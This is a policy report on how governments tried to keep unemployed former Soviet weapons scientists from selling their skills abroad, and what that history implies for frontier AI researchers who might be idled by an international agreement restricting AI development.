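# Keeping Idled Weapons Scientists from Spreading Their Skills, and the Lessons for Frontier AI Researchers

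## Why unemployed weapons experts became a security problem

People who have designed nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles that deliver them, still know how to do it after their government cuts the programme, and another government or an armed group may offer them work. Hiring them is one way to cause proliferation, which is the spread of weapons, weapon materials or the knowledge to make them to states or groups that lack them. Officials usually call this danger brain drain, although the term generally means any loss of experts to other countries or employers. It covers a physicist who leaves Novosibirsk for a university in Illinois as well as one who leaves for Baghdad, but arms-control specialists worry chiefly about the second.

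The victors of the Second World War competed for German rocket and nuclear specialists. But most of the evidence on how to keep weapons experts from taking their skills elsewhere comes from the former Soviet Union, whose successor states inherited a very large number of these experts in 1991 and could not pay them.

### The collapse of Soviet science

In 1991 the Soviet Union had a scientific workforce of 1.5 million and spent as much as 80 percent of its research budget on military projects, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Russia's Science Crisis*. Nearly all the money came from the central government, and most of it disappeared when that government collapsed. State funding for science fell 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to a lecture by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will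 Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science in the New Russia* that funding fell roughly tenfold between 1991 and 1999. The two figures are compatible if the cuts continued after 1994, but both are approximate because severe inflation made it hard to compare budgets of the 1990s with Soviet ones.

A committee of American experts visited the institutes for the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). Arzamas-16, one of the two main Soviet centres for designing nuclear warheads, reported that its state budget was about a quarter of its level before 1991 and that its other income covered barely half of what it needed. At the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, salaries rose from 25 percent of spending in 1991 to 65 percent in 1995,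 while the share for research and equipment fell from 40 or 50 percent to between 5 and 7. The institutes kept people on the payroll but gave them almost nothing to work with. A mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month, often paid months late, and when an institute won a new contract, the money usually went toward arrears.

The nuclear weapons complex included ten closed cities, which outsiders could not freely enter and the Soviet state had kept well supplied. *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described conditions at the two design laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. Scientists there were growing vegetables to supplement their food. By June 1993 a Doctor of Sciences, a rank several years of research above a PhD, earned less than a railway conductor. Neither laboratory paid its staff for two months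 that spring, and pay resumed after the staff held protest rallies in late June. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, the sociologist Theodore Gerber recounts that the director of Chelyabinsk-70, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself in 1996, when his employees had again gone without wages, this time for more than five months.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in May 1994 that $300 to $400 a month would be a livable salary for a scientist in the former Soviet Union. Actual pay was around $100, which left a shortfall of a few hundred dollars per person per month. That was a small sum for both Western governments and states that wanted a bomb.

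### What Western governments feared, and what they could confirm

By 1992 Western governments had received reports that agents from several Middle Eastern countries were in Moscow trying to recruit Soviet specialists. That December, Russian authorities arrested more than 50 rocket scientists from the Makeyev Design Bureau, a leading missile design house, at a Moscow airport. They were on their way to North Korea, which had offered them salaries that were enormous by Russian standards. In March 1993 two working Russian nuclear physicists said on French television that they saw nothing wrong with helping Iraq or Libya get the bomb. Ball and Gerber later surveyed Russian scientists about leaving for Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea.

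Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. All the rocket scientists held the necessary visas, and the authorities stopped them only as they were about to leave, which made the Office of Technology Assessment suspect a sting. The scientific director of Arzamas-16, Vladimir Belugin, said after the June rally that Iraq had offered his laboratory $2 billion for a warhead. He gave no confirmation and was complaining at the time about the lack of American aid. Months earlier he had told a French magazine that the laboratory had lost no workers despite many proposals from Middle Eastern countries.

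The departures that could be counted were mainly to the West or to jobs outside science. Well before the Soviet Union dissolved, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a nuclear physics institute in Siberia had lost 20 of its 400 scientists to the United States, where they could earn $50,000 to $60,000 a year. The physicists traced in *Post-Cold War Diaspora of Russian Particle Physicists* (Shiltsev, 2025) went mainly to Europe and America. Far more people, an estimated 600,000 or 40 percent of the workforce, left science but stayed in the country, which The Wilson Quarterly calls an internal brain drain. According to Schweitzer's *Redirection and Erosion of Russian Brainpower*, few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen.

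Chinese media reportedly claimed that China had recruited up to 3,000 Russian scientists for around $24,000 a year, some of whom stayed in Russia and worked by email. China already had nuclear weapons and fairly advanced missiles, so this was not proliferation in the narrow sense. But the Office of Technology Assessment worried that Russian designs would help China put several warheads on one missile, and that China might pass the technology on, as it reportedly had to Pakistan in the 1980s.

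By the middle of 1994, nobody had confirmed a case of a nuclear expert moving to a state that was seeking the bomb. But the same analysts pointed out that failed attempts to smuggle expertise come to light more easily than successful ones, so a few experts might have moved undetected. Western governments had already acted without waiting for confirmed cases. In November 1992, the United States, Russia, the European Community and Japan signed the agreement for an International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) to fund civilian work by former Soviet weapons scientists.

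### Why know-how is harder to guard than a warhead

Warheads and highly enriched uranium are physical objects, so guards can lock them up, inspectors can measure them, and a theft leaves a measurable shortage. The Soviet system was poor at tracking such material because it had relied on controlling who entered a building and had never kept accurate inventories. Even so, the police sometimes recovered stolen material. About 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium reportedly disappeared from a plant in Glazov, Russia, and turned up in Poland. Several kilograms of submarine fuel stolen from a base at Murmansk were reportedly back in official hands by the summer of 1994, with three naval officers under arrest.

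A physicist who explains a weapon design to a foreign visitor still has the knowledge afterwards, as does his institute, so no inventory will show that anything was passed on, and nobody can take it back. The only sure way to contain the knowledge is to confine the person who has it, which the Soviet Union had in effect done with its closed cities and border police. A Russia that wanted to be a democracy could hardly do the same, and Graham lists how to keep researchers from emigrating while preserving freedom of movement as one of the country's open questions.

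However, a buyer who hires a weapons expert still needs fissile material, machine tools and money to build a nuclear weapon. In a country with none of these, the expert can do little for years.

It also matters what kind of knowledge the buyer gets. Written knowledge is anything a document can record, such as the dimensioned drawing of a rocket engine's fuel pump, and anyone can e-mail it abroad in a minute. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice, often share across a team, and cannot fully write down. For example, a welder may be able to tell from the look of the molten metal that a seam in a fuel tank will leak, a skill that the tank's drawing doesn't contain. A state that steals the drawings may therefore still need to hire the welder, and perhaps the welder's usual team. If so, keeping these people at home keeps some of the knowledge from spreading even after the documents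 have leaked.

The buyer is trying to increase its latent capability and shorten its breakout time. Latent capability is the people, knowledge and equipment that would let an actor build something it does not now have. A country with power reactors, a plant that enriches uranium to fuel them and engineers trained to run both has a latent capability to make nuclear weapons, whether or not its government wants them. Breakout time is how long the actor would need to build the forbidden thing after deciding to do so. If that country would need eighteen months to build a bomb, other governments would have at most that long to notice and respond. Experienced foreigners shorten breakout time because they have already made the mistakes that a new team would have to make.

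### The same question for artificial intelligence

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to stop or limit the development of more capable AI. None exists, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted the articles of one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and fear that AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks could lead to human extinction. Their proposal starts with limits on compute, meaning the specialised chips, and the calculation done on them, that developers need to test ideas and train AI models. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any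 cluster of more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility.

Limits on chips alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²², close to the level below which nobody checks. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and 7.3 days to perform 10²². The draft therefore also covers restricted research, which states would either ban or monitor: better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. People could still use existing models and do research aimed at particular applications,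 such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks.

Frontier AI staff, the researchers and engineers able to build the most capable models, spend much of their time on work that would be restricted. Scher and colleagues therefore warn that technical experts "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement", and cite the ISTC as a precedent. How many would lose their jobs, and for how long, depends on the plan. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades. The nonprofit AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described as a way to delay superintelligence to 2040. Under this plan, the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it five years later. A company has some reason to keep its team together if it expects to restart in five years, but very little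 if the halt will last decades.

### When the comparison helps

The Soviet experience is a useful guide to idled AI researchers only if their skills are scarce, they can take those skills elsewhere, and someone outside the agreement wants them. Each condition is less certain for AI than it was for warheads.

On scarcity, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical. The Russian nuclear complex employed up to a million people, though far fewer of them knew anything vital. But Scher and colleagues also concede that much of the relevant know-how is already spread across private firms. Automation could matter even more. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. According to the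 Institute for Progress, one of the claims in their letter is that the companies are close to fully automating that research. If they are, a buyer who obtained one of their models would need the people who made it much less.

Whether AI researchers can use their skills in another country depends largely on access to chips. A missile engineer in North Korea needs a factory, and an AI researcher needs compute. Under the draft agreement, states outside it would generally be unable to buy compute, so an expert who moved to one might have nothing to work with. That protection could weaken over time, however. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both sides' stock of compute keeps growing. A follower six months behind a halted leader would need twelve months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but under six months if it began two years in. The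 inputs are illustrative and do not estimate any real country's capability, but the shorter catch-up time follows from the growth in compute. An idle team could therefore do more damage the longer the pause went on, unless its skills faded in the meantime.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO members and China sign, and that the states left outside have much less capability to develop frontier AI, though enough to matter. He also thinks every state able to host such development would probably join. The employer to worry about might then be a secret project inside a member state, a possibility that Scher and colleagues take seriously. Border checks, which were part of the Russian answer, would do nothing to stop researchers from joining a project in their own country.

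The two cases also differ in motive. Russian weapons scientists became idle and poor at the same time, and it is hard to tell from the record which condition made foreign offers tempting. Most AI staff who lost their work would not become poor, so pay alone may do less to keep them from taking such offers than it could have done in Arzamas.

A government trying to stop weapons skills from spreading has several tasks, in roughly this order. It has to decide whose skills matter, since it cannot support or watch everyone who ever worked in a laboratory, and learn how skills leave and how much know-how one person can take. Then it can choose between paying scientists to do civilian work at home, moving them to another country, and limiting where they may work and travel. After some years it has to judge whether the programme worked, and decide how to end the support and what to do with the weapons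 team. Planners of a restraint agreement would face the same tasks with AI researchers, but they could begin before anybody lost a job. By contrast, the ISTC opened in March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union ended.

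## Deciding whose skills matter

A government that wants to keep weapons experts from working for someone else needs to know who they are. In early 1992 the CIA was still drawing up its list of the leading Soviet nuclear scientists. Officials meanwhile worked from estimates that ranged from about a thousand people to nearly a million, depending on which skills the estimator counted.

### How many people had critical skills

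In January 1992 Robert Gates, then the CIA's director, told a Senate committee that nearly one million former Soviet citizens worked on producing nuclear weapons and that one or two thousand of them could design one. Kosminsky reported this in *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* (1992), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He also cited an estimate by Stephen Van Evera of MIT that 3,000 to 5,000 people had experience of making plutonium or enriching uranium. For ballistic missiles, Kosminsky gave only a loose figure of tens or even hundreds of thousands of people with useful skills. He did not explain how anyone had arrived at these numbers.

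Which weapons scientists to worry about most depends partly on who is buying their skills. A country that still lacks fissile material may gain much more from someone who has run an enrichment plant than from a warhead designer, while a country that has already bought or stolen the material may gain much more from the designer.

Later estimates covered nuclear, chemical, biological and missile specialists together. In 1991 the US National Academy of Sciences put the number of experts at risk at about 60,000. Officials of the ISTC and its sister body, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), told GAO, the US Congress's auditor, that they thought 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had been working when the Soviet Union collapsed (*Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2001). That range left out thousands of junior scientists and technicians. The State Department, which ran the American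 side of both centres, agreed that no reliable total existed.

The Academy's figure of 60,000 nevertheless became the basis for a target at the US Department of Energy, whose Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention programme began in 1994 and paid former Soviet weapons scientists to work with American companies. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the department subtracted the scientists whom other programmes supported, made assumptions about how many had left the field, and set a target of 17,000. In 2005 a study the department commissioned from the RAND Corporation found that far fewer weapons scientists were by then unemployed or underemployed. The department acknowledged in 2006 that the population had fallen to about 35,000, but its budget request for 2008 still used the 1991 figure.

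Chemical and biological experts were harder to put on a list. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that about fifty research and production centres had worked wholly or partly on biological weapons, and that thousands of their scientists became unemployed or underemployed. The Office of Technology Assessment worried more about nuclear and missile specialists, because their work had few civilian equivalents, while a chemist or microbiologist could more easily find an ordinary job. *Toxic Archipelago* (Smithson, 1999) explains that donors also assumed chemical and biological expertise was common worldwide, so the early grants favoured nuclear scientists. Smithson thought this was a serious mistake, because tens of thousands of chemical and biological weapons staff had lost a dependable income in 1992 and foreign buyers had begun to visit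 their institutes.

Civilian demand gives a microbiologist a way out, but it also gives a foreign weapons programme an innocent pretext for hiring him. Smithson's interviews revealed a more basic problem, which is that some recruits joined weapons institutes without knowing what they were for. The director of one biological institute said that about two years passed before he realised his research was part of a weapons programme. A list of weapons scientists based on job titles would have missed him, and during those two years so would a list based on his own account of his work.

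### Technicians, retirees and administrators

The State Department generally rejected projects if fewer than half the team members were senior weapons scientists, because it regarded junior staff and technicians as a smaller threat. In a RAND briefing, Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) argued that the danger extends to highly skilled technicians, retirees, and key administrators and support staff who can provide sensitive information.

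A technician who has kept enrichment machines running knows which parts fail and what the early signs are, which the machine's designer may not know. A retired designer knows nearly as much as he did in his last year of work, but he has no employer to notice that he has gone abroad. An administrator who understands nothing about warheads may still be able to tell a buyer which people do, which of them need money, and which factory made the special components.

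The programmes were also most likely to lose track of these people. Directors at some of the institutes GAO visited said about half their staff had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, most of them junior scientists, technicians and support staff. By the time the ISTC funded its first projects in 1994 and the STCU in 1995, many of the people RAND's researchers later wanted on the list had already left.

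Adding all these groups would make the list several times longer, but Parachini and colleagues gave a reason not to worry equally about everyone on it. If expertise moved according to supply and demand alone, unpaid experts and rich buyers should have produced many sales. They argue that this model overlooks the barriers and disincentives that kept actual cases rare. A technician with the right skills and no wages may still refuse to sell because he doesn't want to leave his family or is afraid of arrest. Ideally, then, officials would list people by both what they know and how likely they are to sell it. They could learn something about people's knowledge from employment records, but they had very little evidence about who was likely to sell it.

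### Whom the programmes paid

By the end of 2000 the State Department had paid about 9,700 senior scientists through the two centres. GAO calculated that this was between 12 and 32 percent of the people the department wanted to reach, since estimates of that group ranged from 30,000 to 75,000. All the donors together had paid about 21,000, or 28 to 70 percent. The department believed, based on anecdotal evidence, that they had reached about half.

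Even the figure of 9,700 was uncertain, because the scientists' own governments certified that they had worked on weapons and the State Department had no independent way to check. Those governments also decided which proposals went forward. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence had never submitted one, so the department had no access to their senior scientists, even though Russia's intentions for the biological weapons capability it had inherited were unclear. Three-quarters of the scientists paid in 2000 worked on American projects for 100 days or fewer, and the department knew little about what they did for the rest of the year.

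The Energy Department's programme looked worse. The department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO selected 207 of the programme's 929 projects and obtained or reconstructed payment records for 97 of them, covering 6,453 people. Of these, 3,472, or 54 percent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction on their payment forms. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals, or about $2,900 each, compared with about $5,000 each for those who claimed such experience. On a project to develop a high-power accelerator, 66 of the 75 people paid claimed none.

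The programme's guidance required that at least 60 percent of the people on each project have relevant experience from before 1991, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Some laboratory officials running the projects thought the minimum was 50 or 55 percent, and one didn't know there was a minimum. About 15 percent of the people paid had been born in 1970 or later, so they were probably too young to have contributed to Soviet weapons. Officials at Lawrence Livermore defended paying such people, arguing that one generation passes its expertise to the next. An official at Argonne, another American national laboratory, would have questioned including anyone born after the mid-1960s.

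The department said that it put proposals through eight to ten stages of review, but the reviewers had little information about the scientists. The Russian government refused to hand over their résumés, and three American laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask participants about their backgrounds. The list of participants also changed after approval. One project proposed 27 people and later paid 152, and GAO found no evidence that anyone had checked the additional people. In July 2007, the department cancelled a $250,000 project on microorganisms after the Russian project leader told visiting auditors that the institute had never done biological weapons work. An American official had been confident that the project employed former biological weapons scientists.

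The 54 percent figure may not hold for the whole programme, because GAO chose the projects by judgment instead of at random. It also counts people who did not claim a weapons background, and some of them may have had one. When an earlier audit found that 90 percent of the staff on a project to detect biological contamination had no weapons experience, the American laboratory replied that those staff had been told not to discuss it. GAO doubted this because other members of the project had declared their backgrounds freely. Still, self-declaration forms will miss some people who have been told to keep their weapons work secret.

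### Paying people who pose no risk, and missing those who do

A programme that relies on an imperfect list can pay people who pose no risk and miss people who do. Suppose a weapons complex employs 10,000 people, and 500 of them have skills that would seriously help a foreign buyer. Officials can't observe these skills directly, so they rely on job titles and what the institute's director tells them. If this method picks out 80 percent of the critical people and 10 percent of the others, the programme will pay 400 critical people and 950 harmless ones, and 100 critical people will get nothing. About 70 percent of the people it pays pose no risk, even though the method is wrong about only one in ten harmless people, because they far outnumber the critical ones.

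If the officials relax the test so that it picks out 95 percent of the critical people and 30 percent of the others, the programme pays 475 critical people and 2,850 harmless ones. It misses only 25 critical people, but 86 percent of its places now go to people who pose no risk, which an auditor would probably call a scandal. Reaching the extra 75 critical people took 1,975 more places, or about 26 each. At $5,000 a place, that is roughly $130,000 for each additional critical person, which is cheap if even a few of them would have helped somebody build a bomb.

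A high share of harmless people on the payroll doesn't by itself show that a programme is badly run, since a programme may have to include them to miss very few of the people who do pose a risk. The Energy Department is open to criticism because it doesn't seem to have chosen this trade-off. Its staff disagreed about whom they were looking for, and in 2007 it had only just begun its first systematic study of which institutes posed the greatest risk.

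Paying the wrong people can do harm as well as waste money. GAO interviewed officials at 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes, and those at 10 of them said American money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Some of those institutes still did weapons work or could return to it, so the grants may have increased the number of people with dangerous skills. The State Department's reviewers weighed this risk when they considered proposals.

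Auditors could measure the overpayment from payment records, but they had no similar way to count the critical people the programme had missed, because those people were not in its files. This difference probably biases any programme toward a narrow list, because its managers will have to answer for every harmless person they paid but will hear about a missed expert only if he turns up in another country's weapons programme.

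### Counting frontier AI staff

For AI, the equivalent list would start with the people who build the most capable models. Scher and colleagues counted the contributors whom six companies had named for their models. OpenAI named 470 for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 and Meta 559 for Llama 3. The Chinese lists are much shorter, with 199 names for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2. Scher and colleagues raised the total of 2,708 to about 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough to be counted and other companies may also have the talent.

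Within that group they think a few hundred people are critical, citing one interview. In 2025 David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would give the very expensive compute that a frontier model requires. Groups outside the 5,000 are much larger. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip and chip-equipment companies employ around 900,000, although more than half work for Samsung and Huawei, which make many other things. People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI number in the millions or tens of millions.

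The count of 2,708 is less exact than it looks, because contributor lists include only the people a company chose to credit. Google named nearly seven times as many people as the developer of Kimi K2, and nobody outside the two companies can say how much of the gap comes from bigger teams and how much from a more generous policy on credit. If Chinese companies name fewer of their staff, a list based on credits would cover American staff much better than Chinese staff, and the United States would be unlikely to accept that in an agreement between the two countries. Because the lists describe models released in 2024 and 2025, they probably count some people twice who moved between companies, and they leave out everyone hired since. Almost half of the 5,000 is an allowance for companies that nobody counted.

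Luan's figure is an even weaker basis, because he was considering whom an executive would trust with his company's money to produce something better than any existing model. A government that only wants to match an existing model could manage with less gifted people, since it knows that the model can be built and roughly how. Similarly, in 1992 the people who could have been useful to a country starting from nothing far outnumbered the one or two thousand Soviet designers.

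Parachini and colleagues' objection applies here too. The engineers who keep a large cluster of chips running resemble the weapons technicians, and a company may not name them as contributors. Researchers who left before the latest model came out resemble the retirees, and their names will be only on older lists, if anywhere. The staff who buy chips and allocate them among teams may know which experiments worked without being able to write the code.

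In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) gives a larger estimate of the relevant population, putting it at thousands or tens of thousands and calling tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. But he cites the 2025 estimates for this, so the difference comes from defining the population more broadly, and nobody appears to have done a new count.

Planners could ask what each person would need to do damage, instead of relying on names. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of the algorithmic innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them had required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10²¹ operations in total, which eight H100s would finish in a day and a half. The draft agreement would let anyone keep sixteen such chips without monitoring. A researcher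 who can test ideas on that scale could therefore continue in secret, and belongs high on the list. Someone whose work needs thousands of chips is easier to stop by monitoring the chips. But practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher cites research finding that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of the training run. So someone working with sixteen chips would often not know whether he had found anything.

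The two errors also look different when the population is this small. Scher guesses that if an agreement made frontier research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. Applied to 5,000 people, it would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 still at work. A programme that paid all 5,000 would then spend at least 90 percent of its money on people who would have stopped anyway, but it might still be sensible. At an assumed $500,000 each, it would cost $2.5 billion a year, and nobody would have to guess which of the 5,000 were dangerous. The remaining risk would come from people who were never on the list, such as the academics whom Scher considers a separate threat because some may be driven by ideology.

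### When AI systems do the research

These counts all assume that people do the research, but Scher expects this to change. He writes that the frontier companies are working to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. Humans were still important to the process in 2026, he says, but the balance is likely to shift substantially towards AI within several years. He thinks AI systems would probably be doing a large share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement came into force. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing automated research evidently believe the change is close.

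A company can measure its progress toward automating its research by the share of its code that models write, or the share of research tasks they complete. A planner needs to know how many skilled people a secret project would still need if it had a copy of the model, and neither number measures that. A model might write most of a company's code while a few people still decided what was worth trying, and those few would then be more valuable than before.

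Partial automation could make the list matter more. Suppose a secret project needs 100 skilled people, and an agreement has kept 95 percent of the 5,000 frontier staff out of such work. The remaining 250 could staff two projects. If models can do 90 percent of the labour, and the rest divides evenly among the staff, each project needs only ten people, and the same 250 could staff 25. To hold the number at two, the agreement would have to keep out all but 20 people, or 99.6 percent of the staff, even though each expert would be easier to replace.

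If models could do all of the work, a secret project would need the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, and the chips to run them. Weapons programmes never faced quite this problem. Tacit knowledge gave them some protection, because a buyer with stolen drawings still lacked the welder's skill. A model that had learned to do AI research would contain much of that skill in a file that anyone with access could copy.

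Scher points out that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if the models are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But governments could monitor AI systems closely without the legal and moral objections that monitoring people in the same way would raise. The possible measures he lists include preventing companies from developing models that can do AI research and preventing the spread of any that already exist.

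Compute would still limit what a stolen model could do, because the model needs chips to run and more chips to test its ideas. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft agreement, judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI research much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on finding new training runs. But they warned that inspection would get harder the longer capabilities grew before an agreement. Once models can do the research, inspectors have to check what permitted models are doing on permitted chips, and telling forbidden research from ordinary use is much harder than spotting a large training run.

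The people who matter would then include many who have never trained a model. A system administrator with access to a model's weights could hand over more than any single researcher knows, but would not appear on a list compiled from the bylines of technical papers.

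## How skills leave, and how much one person can carry

Some weapons experts tried to emigrate from Russia, which is how most Western officials in 1992 imagined weapons skills would leave the country. Others passed on what they knew on short trips or in lectures, or worked for foreign customers without leaving home, and in some cases their own government had agreed to the sale. Airport police can stop only the people who travel, and the value of stopping them depends on how much a buyer can learn from one person.

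### Emigration

Anatoliy Rubtsov, a Russian who posed as a government official while working for the North Koreans, recruited the missile engineers whom Russian police stopped on their way to North Korea. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, which compiles press and official reports, he began in February 1992 in Miass, the home of the Makeyev Design Bureau. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month when senior scientists in Russia were earning less than $50, by Schweitzer's account. At least 60 specialists eventually took part. In August ten of the recruits travelled to North Korea to check that the offer was real, and nobody stopped them.

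On 15 October police intercepted 32 engineers at Sheremetyevo airport in Moscow, and on 5 November a second group, bringing the total to 64. (The Office of Technology Assessment dated the arrests to December, when South Korean radio reported them.) The authorities kept the first group in a rest house near Moscow for two months before letting them return to Miass. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Georgy Kunadze, also threatened to suspend diplomatic relations with North Korea, which promised in January 1993 not to employ Russian missile or nuclear specialists.

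The engineers were easy to catch because dozens of colleagues from one secret bureau were flying to the same country from the same airport. The ten who went in August were a smaller group and got through. Reports that police also stopped nuclear physicists are much less reliable. South Korean radio reported that 36 of them were at the airport in Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East, but the Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that Khabarovsk reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea.

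It is still unclear whether any of the engineers later reached North Korea. According to an account on the South African news site IOL, American, Russian and South Korean intelligence officials concluded that some of them did, and that they offered blueprints and advice. The account puts the arrests in the summer of 1993, so its details need some caution. Experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* agreed that the North Korean programme had begun with Russian help, but disagreed about whether the help continued after the early 1990s. Arms Control Wonk's *What Is North Korea Capable Of?* (2009) concluded that Makeyev engineers had fairly clearly helped to copy one of their bureau's submarine missiles, although the copy had not yet appeared in public. In June 2016 North Korea successfully tested the Musudan, which appears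 to use the submarine missile's engine and many of its design features. The resemblance is good evidence that the design reached North Korea, but it could have arrived through drawings or finished parts rather than engineers.

Iran recruited more quietly. In December 1998 two American journalists reported that Iran had offered former biological weapons scientists in Russia, Kazakhstan and Moldova up to $5,000 a month. Most refused, but Russian scientists said that at least five colleagues had gone, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999). Schweitzer, who was visiting the same institutes at the time, gives a similar number but took it from the same journalists. An Iranian opposition group claimed in January 1999 that several Russians had signed up, some on one-year contracts, but it had an obvious interest in embarrassing the government.

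Shalkovskyi (2002) reviewed the evidence on chemical and biological experts in *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* and concluded that very few had gone to work on foreign weapons, although Iran and Syria had hired some. His sources were newspapers, journals and websites, so his conclusion does little to confirm the journalists' figure independently.

The scientists who turned Iran down had reasons that did not come from any programme. Few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an unfamiliar culture, even for much more money. Schweitzer adds that biologists who hoped to stay in the mainstream of world science had little to gain in countries where their field was less advanced. About 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the civilian front of the Soviet biological weapons programme, did emigrate to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many others had gone to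 countries that worried Western governments.

### Experts who made the first approach

Igor Domaradskij, who had held a senior post at the biological institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, wrote in a 1995 memoir that he had been desperate for work. He said he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia, in May 1993, but neither replied. He had no obvious reason to invent such a discreditable story, so it is believable, but nobody else appears to have confirmed it. No guard or grant stopped him from offering his knowledge. The people he approached either did not want it or distrusted a stranger offering it.

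Vyacheslav Danilenko worked at Chelyabinsk-70, the warhead design laboratory, from the 1950s until he retired, and was an expert in using explosions to make tiny diamonds for industry. According to *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*, by Albright, Brannan and colleagues, he was in financial trouble when he approached the Iranian embassy in 1995. He obtained a contract and worked in Iran from 1996 to 2002.

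What Danilenko did in Iran is disputed. In a 2011 report quoted in Dombey's *Old News*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, described an unnamed foreign expert. According to the report, the expert had come ostensibly to help Iran make diamonds, but he also lectured on the physics of explosions and helped to build a large vessel for containing explosive experiments. The agency relied partly on information from a member state. Arab News reported that Danilenko told a Russian newspaper he was not a nuclear scientist. He had told the agency's investigators that he thought he was assisting civilian engineering. Porter's *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011) reports that a former IAEA inspector rejected the agency's claim about the vessel and that Danilenko denied having helped to build it.

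Even by his own account, Danilenko worked in Iran for several years after decades at a warhead laboratory. He had retired from Chelyabinsk-70, so he had no employer there who might have objected. Making industrial diamonds is a legitimate business, so he could have given a border guard a truthful, or at least plausible, reason for his trip.

### Trips, teaching and work done at home

In 1992 the press predicted a mass exodus of weapons specialists, which never happened. Schweitzer thought information was more likely to leak during short, officially sanctioned trips abroad. In 1996, 4,084 Russian researchers of all kinds were working in other countries on contracts of more than three months. The published statistics did not list the countries of concern separately, but Schweitzer guessed that several hundred of these researchers had gone to them.

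The clearest case of a trip by a named scientist also involves Iran. In January 1999 the Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported that Anatoliy Makarov, the director of a Russian institute for plant diseases, had led a delegation to Tehran the year before and given his hosts information about using such diseases against crops. Iranian delegations also visited Russian institutes. They usually proposed scientific exchanges or commercial contracts, but two Russian scientists said the visitors had asked them outright to help make biological weapons. Visits like these are hard to police because most of them are harmless. A government that cancelled every exchange would cut off the foreign contact that civilian science needs, and an official who reviews the programme beforehand will not know what the scientists discuss in private.

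By 2000, Parrish and Robinson had come to worry more about scientists teaching foreign students than about scientists emigrating, and in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (2000) they called this "brain drain through training". Their main case is the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg, which trained engineers for the missile industry and had taken in a group of Iranian students. The Russian government closed their programme in July 1998, citing national security. The United States imposed sanctions on the university the same month, so Russia may have acted partly to placate Washington.

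Unlike a visitor, a student can spend several years practising under supervision, which is how people acquire tacit knowledge, and he may return home with classmates who have learned the same methods. His teachers stay in their jobs and break no rule by teaching him. But a university course teaches general engineering, and a graduate has no experience of making a missile work.

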